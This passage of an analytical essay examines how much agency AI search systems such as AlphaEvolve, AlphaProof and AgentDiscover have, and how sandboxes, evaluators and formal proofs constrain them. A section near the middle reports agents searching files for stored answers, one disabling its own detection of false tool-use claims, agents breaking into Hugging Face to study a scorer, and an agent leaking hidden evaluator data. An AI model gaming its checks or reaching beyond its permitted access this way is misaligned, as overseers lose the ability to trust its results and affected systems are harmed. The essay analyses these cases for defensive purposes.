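Even if the statement is correct, its proof can rest on axioms it shouldn't use. Lean accepts axioms without proof and lets users declare new ones, so a proof could declare its own conclusion as an axiom. The `native_decide` command settles a calculation by running a compiled program and adds an axiom, so the proof depends on Lean's compiler being correct as well as its kernel. AlphaProof's final check on axioms guards against both, and other checkers do the same.

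A submission might also redefine a term in the theorem so that the theorem becomes trivial. To catch this, Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. It compares the submitted statement, and every definition it depends on, with a trusted copy, then runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Comparator compiles submissions in a sandbox (an isolated environment), partly because a system with software tools may try to tamper with the files around a checker. Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust Comparator, the kernel and the sandbox.

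The kernel itself could contain a bug that lets a false proof through. *Formal Conjectures* mentions one such bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. But one collection contained 291 misformalised statements, so the kernel seems to be the more reliable part of the system.

### What these failures cost

The failures in this section produced wrong or irrelevant answers, and people lost time finding them. The researchers on the overlap problem learned to restrict what AlphaEvolve could propose, and the correction to problem 728 took two days. In each case the system only output a function or a proof, which had no further effect until somebody read it.

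The harm would be greater if people acted on a false result without noticing. A scheduling rule that exploited a flaw in Google's simulator could have wasted computing capacity after deployment. The researchers guarded against this by testing on recent data, though such a test works best when it does not have the same flaws as the simulator. Laboratory measurements are noisy, so even a repeated test can be wrong.

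## Does a closed action space make a system non-agentic?

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof can make only the moves that people allow them. Whether this makes them non-agentic depends on the definition of agency, which researchers have never agreed on. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the disagreement back to at least 1995, when the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings described a weak and a stronger notion of agency. The weak notion covers systems that run on their own, respond to their surroundings and take the initiative. The stronger notion adds humanlike properties such as beliefs and intentions.

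What developers call a system doesn't settle whether it is agentic either. Hubert and colleagues call AlphaProof an agent, but reinforcement learning researchers use the word for any program that learns by acting and collecting rewards. Three more carefully worded definitions classify the DeepMind systems differently.

### Degrees of agency

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination, rather than giving a yes-or-no definition. For example, a search engine has little agency when someone uses it to write a literature review, because the user chooses the search terms, reads the papers and writes the text. A system that needed only the topic would have more agency.

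Chan and colleagues do not discuss the DeepMind systems, but their definitions suggest these ratings:

| Characteristic | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification: people give the goal but not the method | Medium: people write everything except one function | High: it can rewrite most of a program | High: people supply only the statement |
| Directness of impact: actions affect the world with no human in between | Very low | Very low: people decide whether to use a program | Very low |
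| Goal-directedness: the system acts as if built for a measurable objective | High: a score | High: one or more scores | High: a finished proof, preferably short |
| Long-term planning: decisions depend on one another over time | Low: rounds build on earlier ones, but nothing looks ahead | Low, for the same reason | High: it estimates how many tactics remain |

A closed action space lowers only the rating for directness of impact. The other three characteristics concern how a system works towards its goal, and AlphaProof rates high on all of them.

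Chan and colleagues also discuss factory robots, which can work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. They regard such robots as autonomous but without agency. AlphaProof's reach is similarly narrow, since its tactics affect only a proof. However, AlphaProof selects its own tactics, whereas an engineer specifies a robot's movements.

### Agents and devices

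The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to treat something as having goals when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways: as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, and as an agent, which acts to achieve some goal. If *M<sub>d</sub>* is the probability that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour and *M<sub>g</sub>* is the probability from the agent descriptions, then

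*P*(agent) = *M<sub>g</sub>* / (*M<sub>g</sub>* + *M<sub>d</sub>*),

provided that both kinds of description were equally likely at the start.

Their test world is a grid in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right among four coloured balloons. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps across empty floor, straight towards the red balloon. Under their basic formulas, the goal of reaching the red balloon gives this path a probability of 1/11, and that goal is one of four, so *M<sub>g</sub>* is at least 1/44. The device description has to learn from scratch which of four moves the triangle makes when it faces an empty square, so *M<sub>d</sub>* is only 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least about 87%.

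A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which picks strong moves even without a search. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas the goal of winning at Go is easy to state. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, so its action space is closed, but the goal is still the simpler description.

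AlphaProof's network can be treated the same way, because the goal of finishing proofs in few tactics is a much shorter description than a list of its 3 billion parameters. FunSearch's language model is different. Most of its samples were poor, so the goal of finding large cap sets would predict individual samples badly. The whole FunSearch loop lies somewhere between the two, because its steps and its goal are both easy to describe, but the steps depend on a large language model that is hard to describe.

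### Swapping the evaluator

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that this method looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves exactly as if it wanted to stop the water. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

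They illustrate this with a mouse that starts between two squares. Ice on the floor sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, these probabilities swap. A mouse that learns from repeated trials will start going left, which shows that it was going right because of the cheese.

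For the DeepMind systems, the matching experiment is to change the evaluator and see which parts behave differently.

| Part | After the change | Agent under this definition? |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch's language model | The same prompt produces the same range of programs | No |
| The FunSearch or AlphaEvolve loop, started afresh | Different programs survive | Yes |
| AlphaProof's trained network, with no further learning | The same state produces the same tactics | No |
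| The tree search around that network | It abandons tactics that stop working but keeps its old preference for short proofs | Partly |
| AlphaProof's training process | It learns different tactics and estimates | Yes |

FunSearch is more likely to draw the program behind the 9-point cap set described earlier than the one behind the 8-point set, also in three dimensions. If the evaluator returned minus the number of points, the program behind the smaller set would have the same advantage, and the search would drift towards small sets even though the language model was unchanged.

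Another check is to make the evaluator give every program the same score. FunSearch would then put all the programs in one group, where it favours shorter ones, so it would no longer favour large sets. This confirms that the loop builds large sets because they raise the score.

Testing FunSearch with a reversed evaluator requires a new run because FunSearch stores old scores. If someone reversed the evaluator halfway through a run, old programs with scores such as 9 would still outrank new ones with scores such as −8, and the search would keep building on the old programs. Kenton and colleagues similarly apply a change to every trial and look at the result once learning has settled.

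AlphaProof's network can run without further learning. *Formal Conjectures* evaluated a slightly updated version this way, with tree search but no test-time reinforcement learning. If Lean stopped accepting `simp`, the tactic that finished the short proof of "*Q* and *P*" in one step, the network would keep proposing it, much as a thermostat would keep switching on a heater that someone had rewired to cool the room. The tree search would discard the failed tactic and could still find the longer proof. If people decided to reward long proofs instead, neither the network nor the search would respond, because both rely on estimates learned under the old reward. More training would change those estimates.

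Kenton and colleagues also conclude that in reinforcement learning generally, the training process is an agent and the frozen system it produces usually isn't. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

AlphaEvolve's language model is harder to classify, because its prompt can include scores and an explanation of the problem. If a user wrote that small sets now score best, the model would probably write different programs without any retraining. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans adapt when told that their actions have new consequences, which is what the user has told the model. One could still say that only the model's input has changed, as when a thermostat reads a new temperature. The definition was not written with prompted language models in mind, and I don't think it gives a firm verdict.

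## What changes when the searcher gets software tools

A closed action space is a property of the harness, the human-written code that controls what a model sees, what it may do and what happens to its output. Developers can therefore open the action space without retraining the model or changing the evaluator. They have done so in steps over the past two years, and something different limits the system at each step.

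### A model inside a fixed loop

Novikov and colleagues summarise AlphaEvolve's main loop in six lines of code, only one of which involves the language model. The model receives a prompt and returns text. It can't request a different program, test an idea before submitting it or stop the loop.

However, the evaluators run the text as a program, and a program can do whatever its computer allows, which may include opening files or using the network. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve therefore need both a loop that restricts the model to writing code and an environment that restricts what the code can do when it runs.

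### A model with a compiler and search tools

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gives general language models a set of tools for proving theorems in Lean, without prescribing how to divide up the problem. The model edits a proof file, and Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns the errors and the goals that remain. The model can also search Mathlib, look up definitions and run separate fragments of Lean code. When it submits the file, another program checks the proof. If the check fails, a second model summarises the attempt and the first one continues from there.

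h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam competition problems with all its tools, and 49 without the ones for searching, looking up definitions and running fragments. On five of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, h1 used the same Gemini model as that system and succeeded in 82.5% of attempts, at an average of $121 per success. The full AlphaProof Nexus succeeded in 76%, at $317 per success. AlphaProof Nexus still did better on the problem about bases 3 and 4, where all sixteen h1 attempts ended because Lean ran out of time.

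h1 accepts a proof on much the same terms as AlphaProof, and its final checker runs in an isolated environment. But the action space is no longer strictly closed. Lean is a programming language, so a tool that runs Lean code can do more than test proofs.

### An agent that runs the whole search

In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent, a language model that can write and run code and choose its next step, run the search. They argue that better models can improve a search planned by an agent but not one whose strategy is fixed in advance. They also cite a comparison of 30 fixed strategies in which none reliably beat a simple baseline.

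A session of AgentDiscover goes as follows:

1. The agent queries a database of all earlier ideas, programs and scores.
2. It runs experiments in its own workspace, and writes new tools if it needs them.
3. It submits a program, along with a prediction of the score.
4. A server runs the evaluator and returns the score, the distance to the target and the number of submissions left.

Steps 1 to 4 repeat until the agent stalls, reaches a limit or finds that continuing would take more resources than starting again. It then writes down a lesson and stops. A new agent takes over with the same database and tools but no memory of the previous agent's reasoning. AlphaEvolve's rule of keeping the best program of each kind becomes a single database query, which the agent can use, combine with other rules or ignore.

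An optional second agent reads the records of past sessions and writes advice on how to search. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested this by copying a run at 15 points and giving the advice only to the copy. With advice, the next agent beat the previous best score within two submissions in 73% of cases, compared with 33% without it.

The table compares five systems on the task of writing a program that finishes in as few processor cycles as possible on a simulated chip. All five used Claude Opus 5 and the same evaluator.

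| System | What directs the search | Fewest cycles for $25 | Fewest cycles for $118 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | Fixed rules | 1,248 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Fixed rules | 1,344 | 1,156 |
| EvoX | Rules that the system can replace when progress stalls | 1,225 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | Agents | 1,257 | 1,148 |
| AgentDiscover | An agent | 1,016 | 960 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any of the other systems did with $118. But CORAL, which also lets agents run the search, finished behind EvoX, so putting an agent in charge doesn't guarantee a better result. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute AgentDiscover's advantage over CORAL to cheaper use of context, the text the model rereads at every step.

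On eleven other optimisation tasks, all with Claude Opus 4.6 and at most 100 submissions, AgentDiscover had the best score on seven and tied for the best on four. Its programs would have come first in seven past programming contests. It also lowered the best known bound for an inequality that AlphaEvolve had worked on. The new bound is 1.50274, compared with AlphaEvolve's 1.5053, but other systems had already come close to it, and AgentDiscover could search the web for this task. Each of these results comes from a single run, so the small margins may be luck. The researchers haven't analysed which search strategies the agents used.

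The agent can now plan, experiment and write its own tools, so the boundary depends on how the developers separate its workspace from everything else. AgentDiscover keeps its evaluator outside the agent's container, a sealed-off environment on the computer. The server copies each submitted program into another container and runs it there without network access. The agent can read the database but can write to it only through fixed tools. The server records what the agent read separately from what it reports having used.

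This boundary is weaker around the agent's own container, which needs a network connection to reach its language model. For most tasks the developers removed the web tools, but they also relied on an instruction in the prompt not to look up results online.

### A system that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, described in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), is a coding agent that also rewrites its own code. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs have been infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change first and then tests whether the new version does better on coding tasks.

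The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it selects some of them as parents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. Only new agents that still work join the archive. Keeping many agents lets the search follow several lines of development at once instead of depending on the latest version.

People control how the system maintains the archive and selects parents. The agents cannot change these procedures, and *Darwin Godel Machine* leaves that ability to future work. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent make the procedure for self-modification editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, so a person has little opportunity to review a tool before the agent uses it. In systems like these, the remaining limits are the tests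 and whatever isolates the agent from the rest of the computer.

### AlphaEvolve inside Google

AlphaEvolve remained a fixed loop, but Google has put its programs to work in its own infrastructure. The function it evolved for scheduling jobs in data centres is short enough to check by hand. If a job would use a fraction *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

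−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when *c* and *m* are equal. The function therefore favours machines on which the job would use the same fraction of the free processors as of the free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 10 processors and 40 GB free has *c* = *m* = 0.2 and scores −2.4. A machine with 4 processors and 80 GB free has *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1, and scores −5.8. The job goes to the first machine. On the second, it would have left 72 GB of memory free but only 2 processors.

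The table shows what AlphaEvolve changed in four parts of Google's systems and how people tested each change.

| Part | Result | Testing and approval |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | Simulation, then recent data the search had not used; measurements after deployment agreed with the simulation |
| Matrix code for training Gemini | 23% faster, which cuts Gemini's training time by 1% | Timing on real chips; half of the matrix shapes kept back for a final test |
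| Arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Simpler circuit without some unnecessary bits | Verification tests, then approval by the chip's designers |
| Low-level code for a language model's attention step | Core 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster | Comparison with the original on random inputs; experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs |

The circuit result was modest, because other tools later in the design process independently found the same simplification. Novikov and colleagues still see value in finding it early and expressing it in a language that chip engineers already read.

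Speeding up Gemini's training creates a feedback loop because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write its programs. Faster training makes the next Gemini cheaper to produce, and a better Gemini should help AlphaEvolve find further savings. Novikov and colleagues also suggest training future models on the results AlphaEvolve gets with current ones, which would strengthen the loop.

So far the loop is weak. A 23% speed-up that saves 1% of training time implies that this code takes up only about 5% of training. Even if it took no time, that would save only about another 4%, so larger gains would have to come from other parts of the process.

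Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) kept human review in place when they applied AlphaEvolve to software that calculates with encrypted data without decrypting it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* reports that 24 hours of search made one central operation 2.5 times faster. The evaluator rejected programs that gave wrong answers on random inputs or weakened the encryption below a standard level, partly to prevent the search from exploiting the speed score. A programmer then reviewed the best program before adding it to the software library. The researchers would like an automatic check that new code always behaves the same as the old, but they describe this as an unsolved research problem.

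Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service provides the language models, the program database and the component that writes prompts, while customers design the evaluator. The customer's own software collects candidate programs from the service, runs them and sends back the scores (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

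The quality of the evaluator and the isolation of the code it runs now vary from customer to customer. Some customers keep people in charge. In Google's launch announcement, a director at the software company JetBrains says its engineers still own the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. The announcement also reports large gains, such as a 10.4% improvement in warehouse routing at FM Logistic, but these figures come from Google and its customers, not from independent tests.

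### When agents act on the evaluator's surroundings

Earlier sections covered searches that exploit errors in the evaluator's mathematics. An agent with tools can also act on the files, programs and networks around the evaluator, and researchers have reported several such cases.

Moalla and colleagues found that models in h1 sometimes used their Lean tools to search the system's files for a stored solution. There was none, and the researchers changed the prompt to say so and to tell the models that looking was a waste of effort.

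In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers tried to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. One modified agent scored well by disabling part of the detection instead of correcting the behaviour.

In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which tests AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

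A smaller case in AgentDiscover shows how hard it is to close every route to hidden data. In one task, a program must predict a workload and distribute it across computers, so the evaluator has to keep the real workload hidden. The agent's workspace contained no copy of it, but the submitted programs could reach it while the evaluator ran them, and the agent received whatever they printed as feedback. In the strongest run, this raised the score from 0.153, the best achieved without the hidden data, to 0.201. A filter that searched programs for suspicious words did not stop the agent from reaching the data. Farahbakhsh and colleagues then removed the data from the place where programs ran and stopped returning the programs' printed output.

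### Isolation does the work

Fixing the test in advance did not prevent the behaviour in these cases. An evaluator scores only what it receives, so an honest proof gets the same verdict whether or not the agent searched through files before submitting it. If an agent manages to change what the evaluator receives, the evaluator may reward it for doing so. A fixed score can even give an agent a reason to investigate the scorer, as METR's finding suggests happened in July.

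Isolation explains the different outcomes better. The h1 models found nothing because the developers had put no solutions within reach, and the final check ran elsewhere. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detection depended on code that the agent could edit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, but the isolation failed. Isolation is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because people can make mistakes in the software that enforces it, and an agent with many attempts can find them.

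One largely correct reply is that the agents in these cases were general agents, not FunSearch-type loops. FunSearch's language model can only complete a function and never learns what happened to that function, so it can't investigate the scorer. The Hugging Face agents were also being tested on hacking skills, which makes attempts to break into systems much more likely. None of the cases shows a fixed loop attacking the computer it runs on, and giving a model fewer tools reduces what can go wrong.

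Even a fixed loop needs isolation, because it runs code that a model has written. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators used in earlier work ran the candidate program in the same process as the scorer, so a program could report its own score. This can happen without an agent, because a search that rewards high scores would keep such a program if the model happened to write one.

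The reply also applies to fewer and fewer systems. AgentDiscover and h1 did better than more rigid systems on many tasks, so researchers have a strong incentive to give models more freedom. But models may not need every tool. Removing any single tool from h1 reduced the number of problems it solved by at most four on the benchmarks that Moalla and colleagues tested, so developers could drop the riskiest tool and lose little performance. They would still need to isolate the remaining tools, because compiling a Lean file also runs code that the model wrote.

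## What changes when the evaluator is a physical experiment

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. Researchers can simulate or automate only some experiments in the natural sciences, so tasks that need manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

If a robot could mix, heat and measure a new material without human help and return a number, as AlphaEvolve's `evaluate` function does, the loop of proposing, scoring and keeping the best candidates could continue as before. But the formal domain provided more than a number, and the robot would not replace the rest.

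### What the formal domain supplied

A formal domain allows exact checking. The cap set evaluator counts points, and Lean's kernel accepts or rejects a proof. A laboratory instrument returns a reading with some error, and the reading is usually a proxy for the result people want. For example, a test may show that a compound blocks a protein in a dish, but people want a drug that helps patients.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) compares the claims that different kinds of evidence can support. A proof or program that passes its check satisfies the stated constraints. A self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the next experiment and machines carry it out, can show that it made or improved a material under particular conditions and by particular measurements. That result doesn't by itself show that the material is new, that anyone understands why it works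 or that it is ready for use. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments of its own.

Checking in a formal domain also has no side effects. A bad `priority` function only produces a small cap set, and a failed tactic only produces an error message, but a failed experiment can break a vessel or contaminate the bench.

Repeating an evaluation on a computer takes very little time. FunSearch drew about a million samples. If each had been a ten-minute experiment, one machine working day and night would have needed 19 years. AlphaEvolve's thousands of samples would be more practical in a laboratory, since 3,000 such experiments would take three weeks. But its search mode, which can try millions of constructions for each call to the model, has no laboratory counterpart.

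A search on a computer can also return to an earlier state. AlphaProof, for example, keeps every state of a proof and can go back to any of them. A chemist who has heated a sample can't undo the heating, so she has to make another sample, which will differ slightly from the original.

In Lean, people know everything an action can do, because a tactic changes only the proof state. A laboratory command has effects that its wording leaves out. For example, a command to heat a mixture to 80 degrees may also release a gas or crack the glass. Even a complete list of the commands a robot accepts would not tell people everything those commands might cause.

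FunSearch needs only computers and electricity, which people provide before the run, but physical experiments also use up chemicals, instrument time and often somebody's labour. If developers let a system order its own supplies, it acts on suppliers and bank accounts as well as on samples. Chan and colleagues count directness of impact towards agency. It was very low for all three DeepMind systems, and a laboratory raises it even if the search method stays the same.

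These losses arise when a test is expensive, irreversible or dangerous, not simply because it measures something physical. When AlphaEvolve sped up the matrix code used to train Gemini, its evaluator timed each candidate on real chips, but that measurement is quick to repeat and a slow program does no damage.

### Picking the luckiest measurement

Measurement error does more harm in a search than in a single test, because a search picks out the highest reading. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 equally good materials, and each reading is the true value plus a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average of all the readings will be about right, but the highest reading will, on average, be about 3.2σ too high.

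The exaggeration grows with the size of the search:

| Equally good candidates tested | Average error of the best reading |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ too high |
| 100 | 2.5σ too high |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ too high |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ too high |

If every material has a strength of 500 units and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 20, the highest of 1,000 measurements will be about 565. The laboratory would seem to have found a 13% improvement when there is none.

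Real candidates differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Let the true values vary from candidate to candidate with standard deviation τ. The readings then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and on average the genuine share of a reading's lead is

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If the true differences between materials are as large as the measurement errors (τ = σ), the best of 1,000 readings is about 4.6σ above the average, and the material that produced it is about 2.3σ above. The search has found a good material, but its measured advantage is about twice the real one. If the true differences are only a third as large as the errors, nine tenths of the measured advantage comes from measurement error.

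Evolutionary search would make the problem worse because it builds new candidates from the highest-scoring ones. FunSearch stores each program's score and relies on it from then on, which is safe when a second run would give the same score. With noisy readings, a lucky candidate would keep its high score and keep appearing in prompts. FunSearch also groups programs with identical scores, which noisy readings would almost never produce.

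The standard remedy is replication. The average of *k* independent measurements has an error of σ/√*k*, so measuring all 1,000 materials four times would halve the exaggeration to about 1.6σ, but it would take 4,000 experiments. Measuring everything once and then measuring the best 20 four more times each takes only 1,080.

The new averages must exclude the original reading, because including it would bring back some of its luck. Choosing the best of the 20 also favors lucky readings. If all 20 were equally good, the highest new average would still be about 0.9σ too high. The laboratory should therefore measure the final winner again and report only that result.

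Repeating a measurement removes only the errors that change from one measurement to the next. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high does so every time. A held-out test, whose results the search never uses, can catch this kind of error if it changes the source of the error, for example by using another instrument, a new batch of ingredients or another laboratory. Google's test of its scheduling rule on unseen workloads followed the same principle.

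A held-out test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If people send the search's best candidate back each time it fails and test the next one until something passes, they are selecting on the held-out readings too.

### When testing is an act

A formal evaluator protects people by rejecting bad candidates. When FunSearch discards a program, the program has had no effect outside the search. In a laboratory, machines have to carry out a candidate before anyone can score it, so a mixture that explodes can do damage before it gets a low score.

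The risk therefore depends on how many candidates the system tests, not on how many it accepts or how accurately the evaluator scores them. If one experiment in 10,000 causes an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 9.5% in a search with 1,000 experiments and 63% in a search with 10,000.

A material can also cause harm after scoring well. A coating may pass an hour-long hardness test and then slowly poison the water that runs over it. Even if the test measured hardness correctly, its score would not reveal this harm.

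To prevent harm, a screen has to predict which candidates are dangerous before the experiment runs. This is harder than scoring, because scoring is based on what a candidate has already done. If one proposal in 100 is dangerous and the screen misses 1% of the dangerous ones, then on average one dangerous experiment will go ahead for every 10,000 proposals.

That estimate assumes that dangerous candidates are no more likely than others to pass the screen. In a search for fuels that release more energy, the best-scoring candidates may well be the most dangerous. The search would then keep proposing variations on whatever the screen had let through.

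### Simulators and fixed lists

A simulator keeps the evaluator inside the computer. A candidate that fails there harms no one, and the system can repeat the test as often as needed. This worked well for Google's job scheduling, where measurements after deployment agreed with the simulation.

Conditions were favourable, though, because the rule could only rank suitable machines and the simulator could replay records of the system the rule would later run on. A simulator of a new chemical has no such records, because nobody has made it yet.

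A simulator's errors are harder to find than measurement noise because a second run gives the same wrong number. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good and the simulator misjudges each by a different amount, with standard deviation *s*. The top-scoring candidate will look about 3.2*s* better than it is, and only a real experiment can reveal this.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of models that predict the consequences of actions, similarly concludes that good predictions do not establish that a system built on such a model is safe. Errors in the system's observations, memory or predictions can lead to unsafe decisions and can persist when the system updates itself. Search adds another difficulty because it looks for exceptional cases, which a model's average accuracy may not reflect.

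Language models are another possible substitute for experiments, and they can already supply some of AlphaEvolve's scores. Novikov and colleagues did not optimise the system for this, but they suggest that a model could comment on high-level ideas before a later stage that uses code execution. A model could comment on proposed experiments in the same way, but its opinion would still be a prediction of the laboratory result.

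A different compromise allows real experiments but only from a fixed list. Suppose people choose ten temperatures, ten durations and ten mixtures of two ingredients. That gives 1,000 recipes, and software decides which to try next. Running a recipe has effects outside the computer, so this is not a formal domain. But the system can't run anything else, and in that sense its action space stays closed. People can check the list before the run and remove any recipe that looks risky. The list stays the same however sophisticated the search method is.

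The list has to consist of whole recipes, because settings that are safe separately can be dangerous together. The highest temperature may be safe for a minute, and the longest duration may be safe at room temperature, but combining the two may start a fire. Similarly, bleach and an acidic cleaner can each be safe to use alone but release chlorine gas when mixed.

Sequences matter too. If a system chooses one of ten doses of a drug each day, a doctor can check all ten. But there are ten million possible sequences over a week, and a dose that is safe once may not be safe seven days in a row. The doctor would also need a rule for the week's total dose.

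A fixed list also limits what the system can discover. It can find the best of 1,000 listed recipes but not a recipe that uses an ingredient nobody included. FunSearch's fixed skeleton involves the same trade-off.

### Rebuilding the limits

When a fixed list is too narrow, developers can try to restore the missing protections one at a time. For example, they can fix the protocol, so that people write the procedure and the system fills in a few values within set ranges. The equipment can physically enforce some of these ranges, for instance with a heater too weak to take the vessel above 90 degrees, whatever temperature the software sets.

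The laboratory can also screen materials by comparing each requested ingredient or product with a list of hazardous ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and counts this among the tasks that need no complex specification. A DNA sequence is a string of letters, so a computer can compare it exactly with a list of forbidden strings. The comparison can't determine whether a sequence that is not on the list would be dangerous, because that depends on biology.

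A budget limits how many experiments the system may run and how much material it may use. If one experiment in 10,000 causes an accident, a limit of 200 keeps the chance of an accident to about 2%. Using small quantities makes each accident less serious. The best result is also less exaggerated in a smaller search. Among 200 equally good candidates, the highest measurement is on average about 2.7σ too high.

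Unlike screening, a budget requires no prediction about chemistry or biology. A counter can enforce it exactly, as long as the system cannot change the counter. The system must also be unable to change the ranges or the list of forbidden materials, for the same reasons that isolation is important for agents with software tools.

### Proving that a system is safe

Dalrymple and colleagues want to bring back proof with an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

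They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions may change after the test. They compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

A small example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose software controls the heater under a vessel, and the specification is that the temperature must never exceed 90 degrees. The software checks the temperature every minute and turns the heater on only if the reading is 84 or less. According to the world model, a minute of heating raises the temperature by at most 6 degrees, and the temperature never rises while the heater is off. In Lean, with `T` as the temperature now and `T'` as the temperature a minute later, the claim is:

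```lean
theorem stays_safe (T T' : ℕ) (start : T ≤ 90)
    (heaterOn : T ≤ 84 → T' ≤ T + 6)
    (heaterOff : 84 < T → T' ≤ T) :
    T' ≤ 90 := by
  by_cases h : T ≤ 84
  · have := heaterOn h
    omega
  · have := heaterOff (by omega)
    omega
```

The proof has two cases. If `T` is 84 or less, then `T'` is at most 84 + 6 = 90. If `T` is higher, the heater is off and `T'` is no higher than `T`, which is at most 90. The `omega` tactic does the arithmetic. Since the theorem applies to every minute in turn, a vessel that starts at 90 degrees or less never goes above 90.

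The lines `heaterOn` and `heaterOff` are the world model. Lean takes them as given, so whether a proof holds for a real heater depends on where they come from. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The table adds an example for the heater.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | Software that learned to control heaters from past runs |
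| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that predicts the next temperature |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against scientific ones | A learned model that gives enough weight to published theories of heat |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Equations for the vessel that a chemist has checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Equations for the vessel with a proof that they follow from basic physics |
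| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the software never turns the heater on when the sensor reads above 84 |

Level 5 gives the strongest assurance, but in the example it covers only the software, so the proof would hold even if the sensor and the vessel both failed. Dalrymple and colleagues expect real systems to mix levels, with stronger models for engineered parts and weaker ones for people and society.

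The specification can be as hard to write as the model. For automated medical research, they suggest a limit on how harmful the molecules it identifies may be, which requires a definition of harm. A system could exploit a simple substitute for that definition, as it could any flawed evaluator. They therefore recommend defining safety for the whole system when its parts are hard to specify. In a laboratory, "no toxic gas leaves the sealed cabinet" is easier to formalise than "no candidate is toxic".

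Verifiers also vary in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues describe eleven levels, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing is near the bottom. A strong guarantee needs at least a method that calculates how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

Producing such guarantees now takes much specialised work, so they propose training AI to do it. Their example is an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts, so none of its actions would meaningfully influence the real world. AlphaProof already comes close to this, so a system with a closed action space could help check systems that act outside one.

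### A proof covers only its model

The main objection is that the proof guarantees nothing about the physical system if the model is wrong. Suppose the vessel contains ingredients that give off heat as they react. The temperature can then rise while the heater is off, which makes the assumption `heaterOff` false. Lean would still accept the theorem, and the vessel could still overheat. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that similar failures have happened in practice, where attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

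Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the problem is general, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he argues, the data available to software about starting conditions would rarely be accurate enough for a strong proof.

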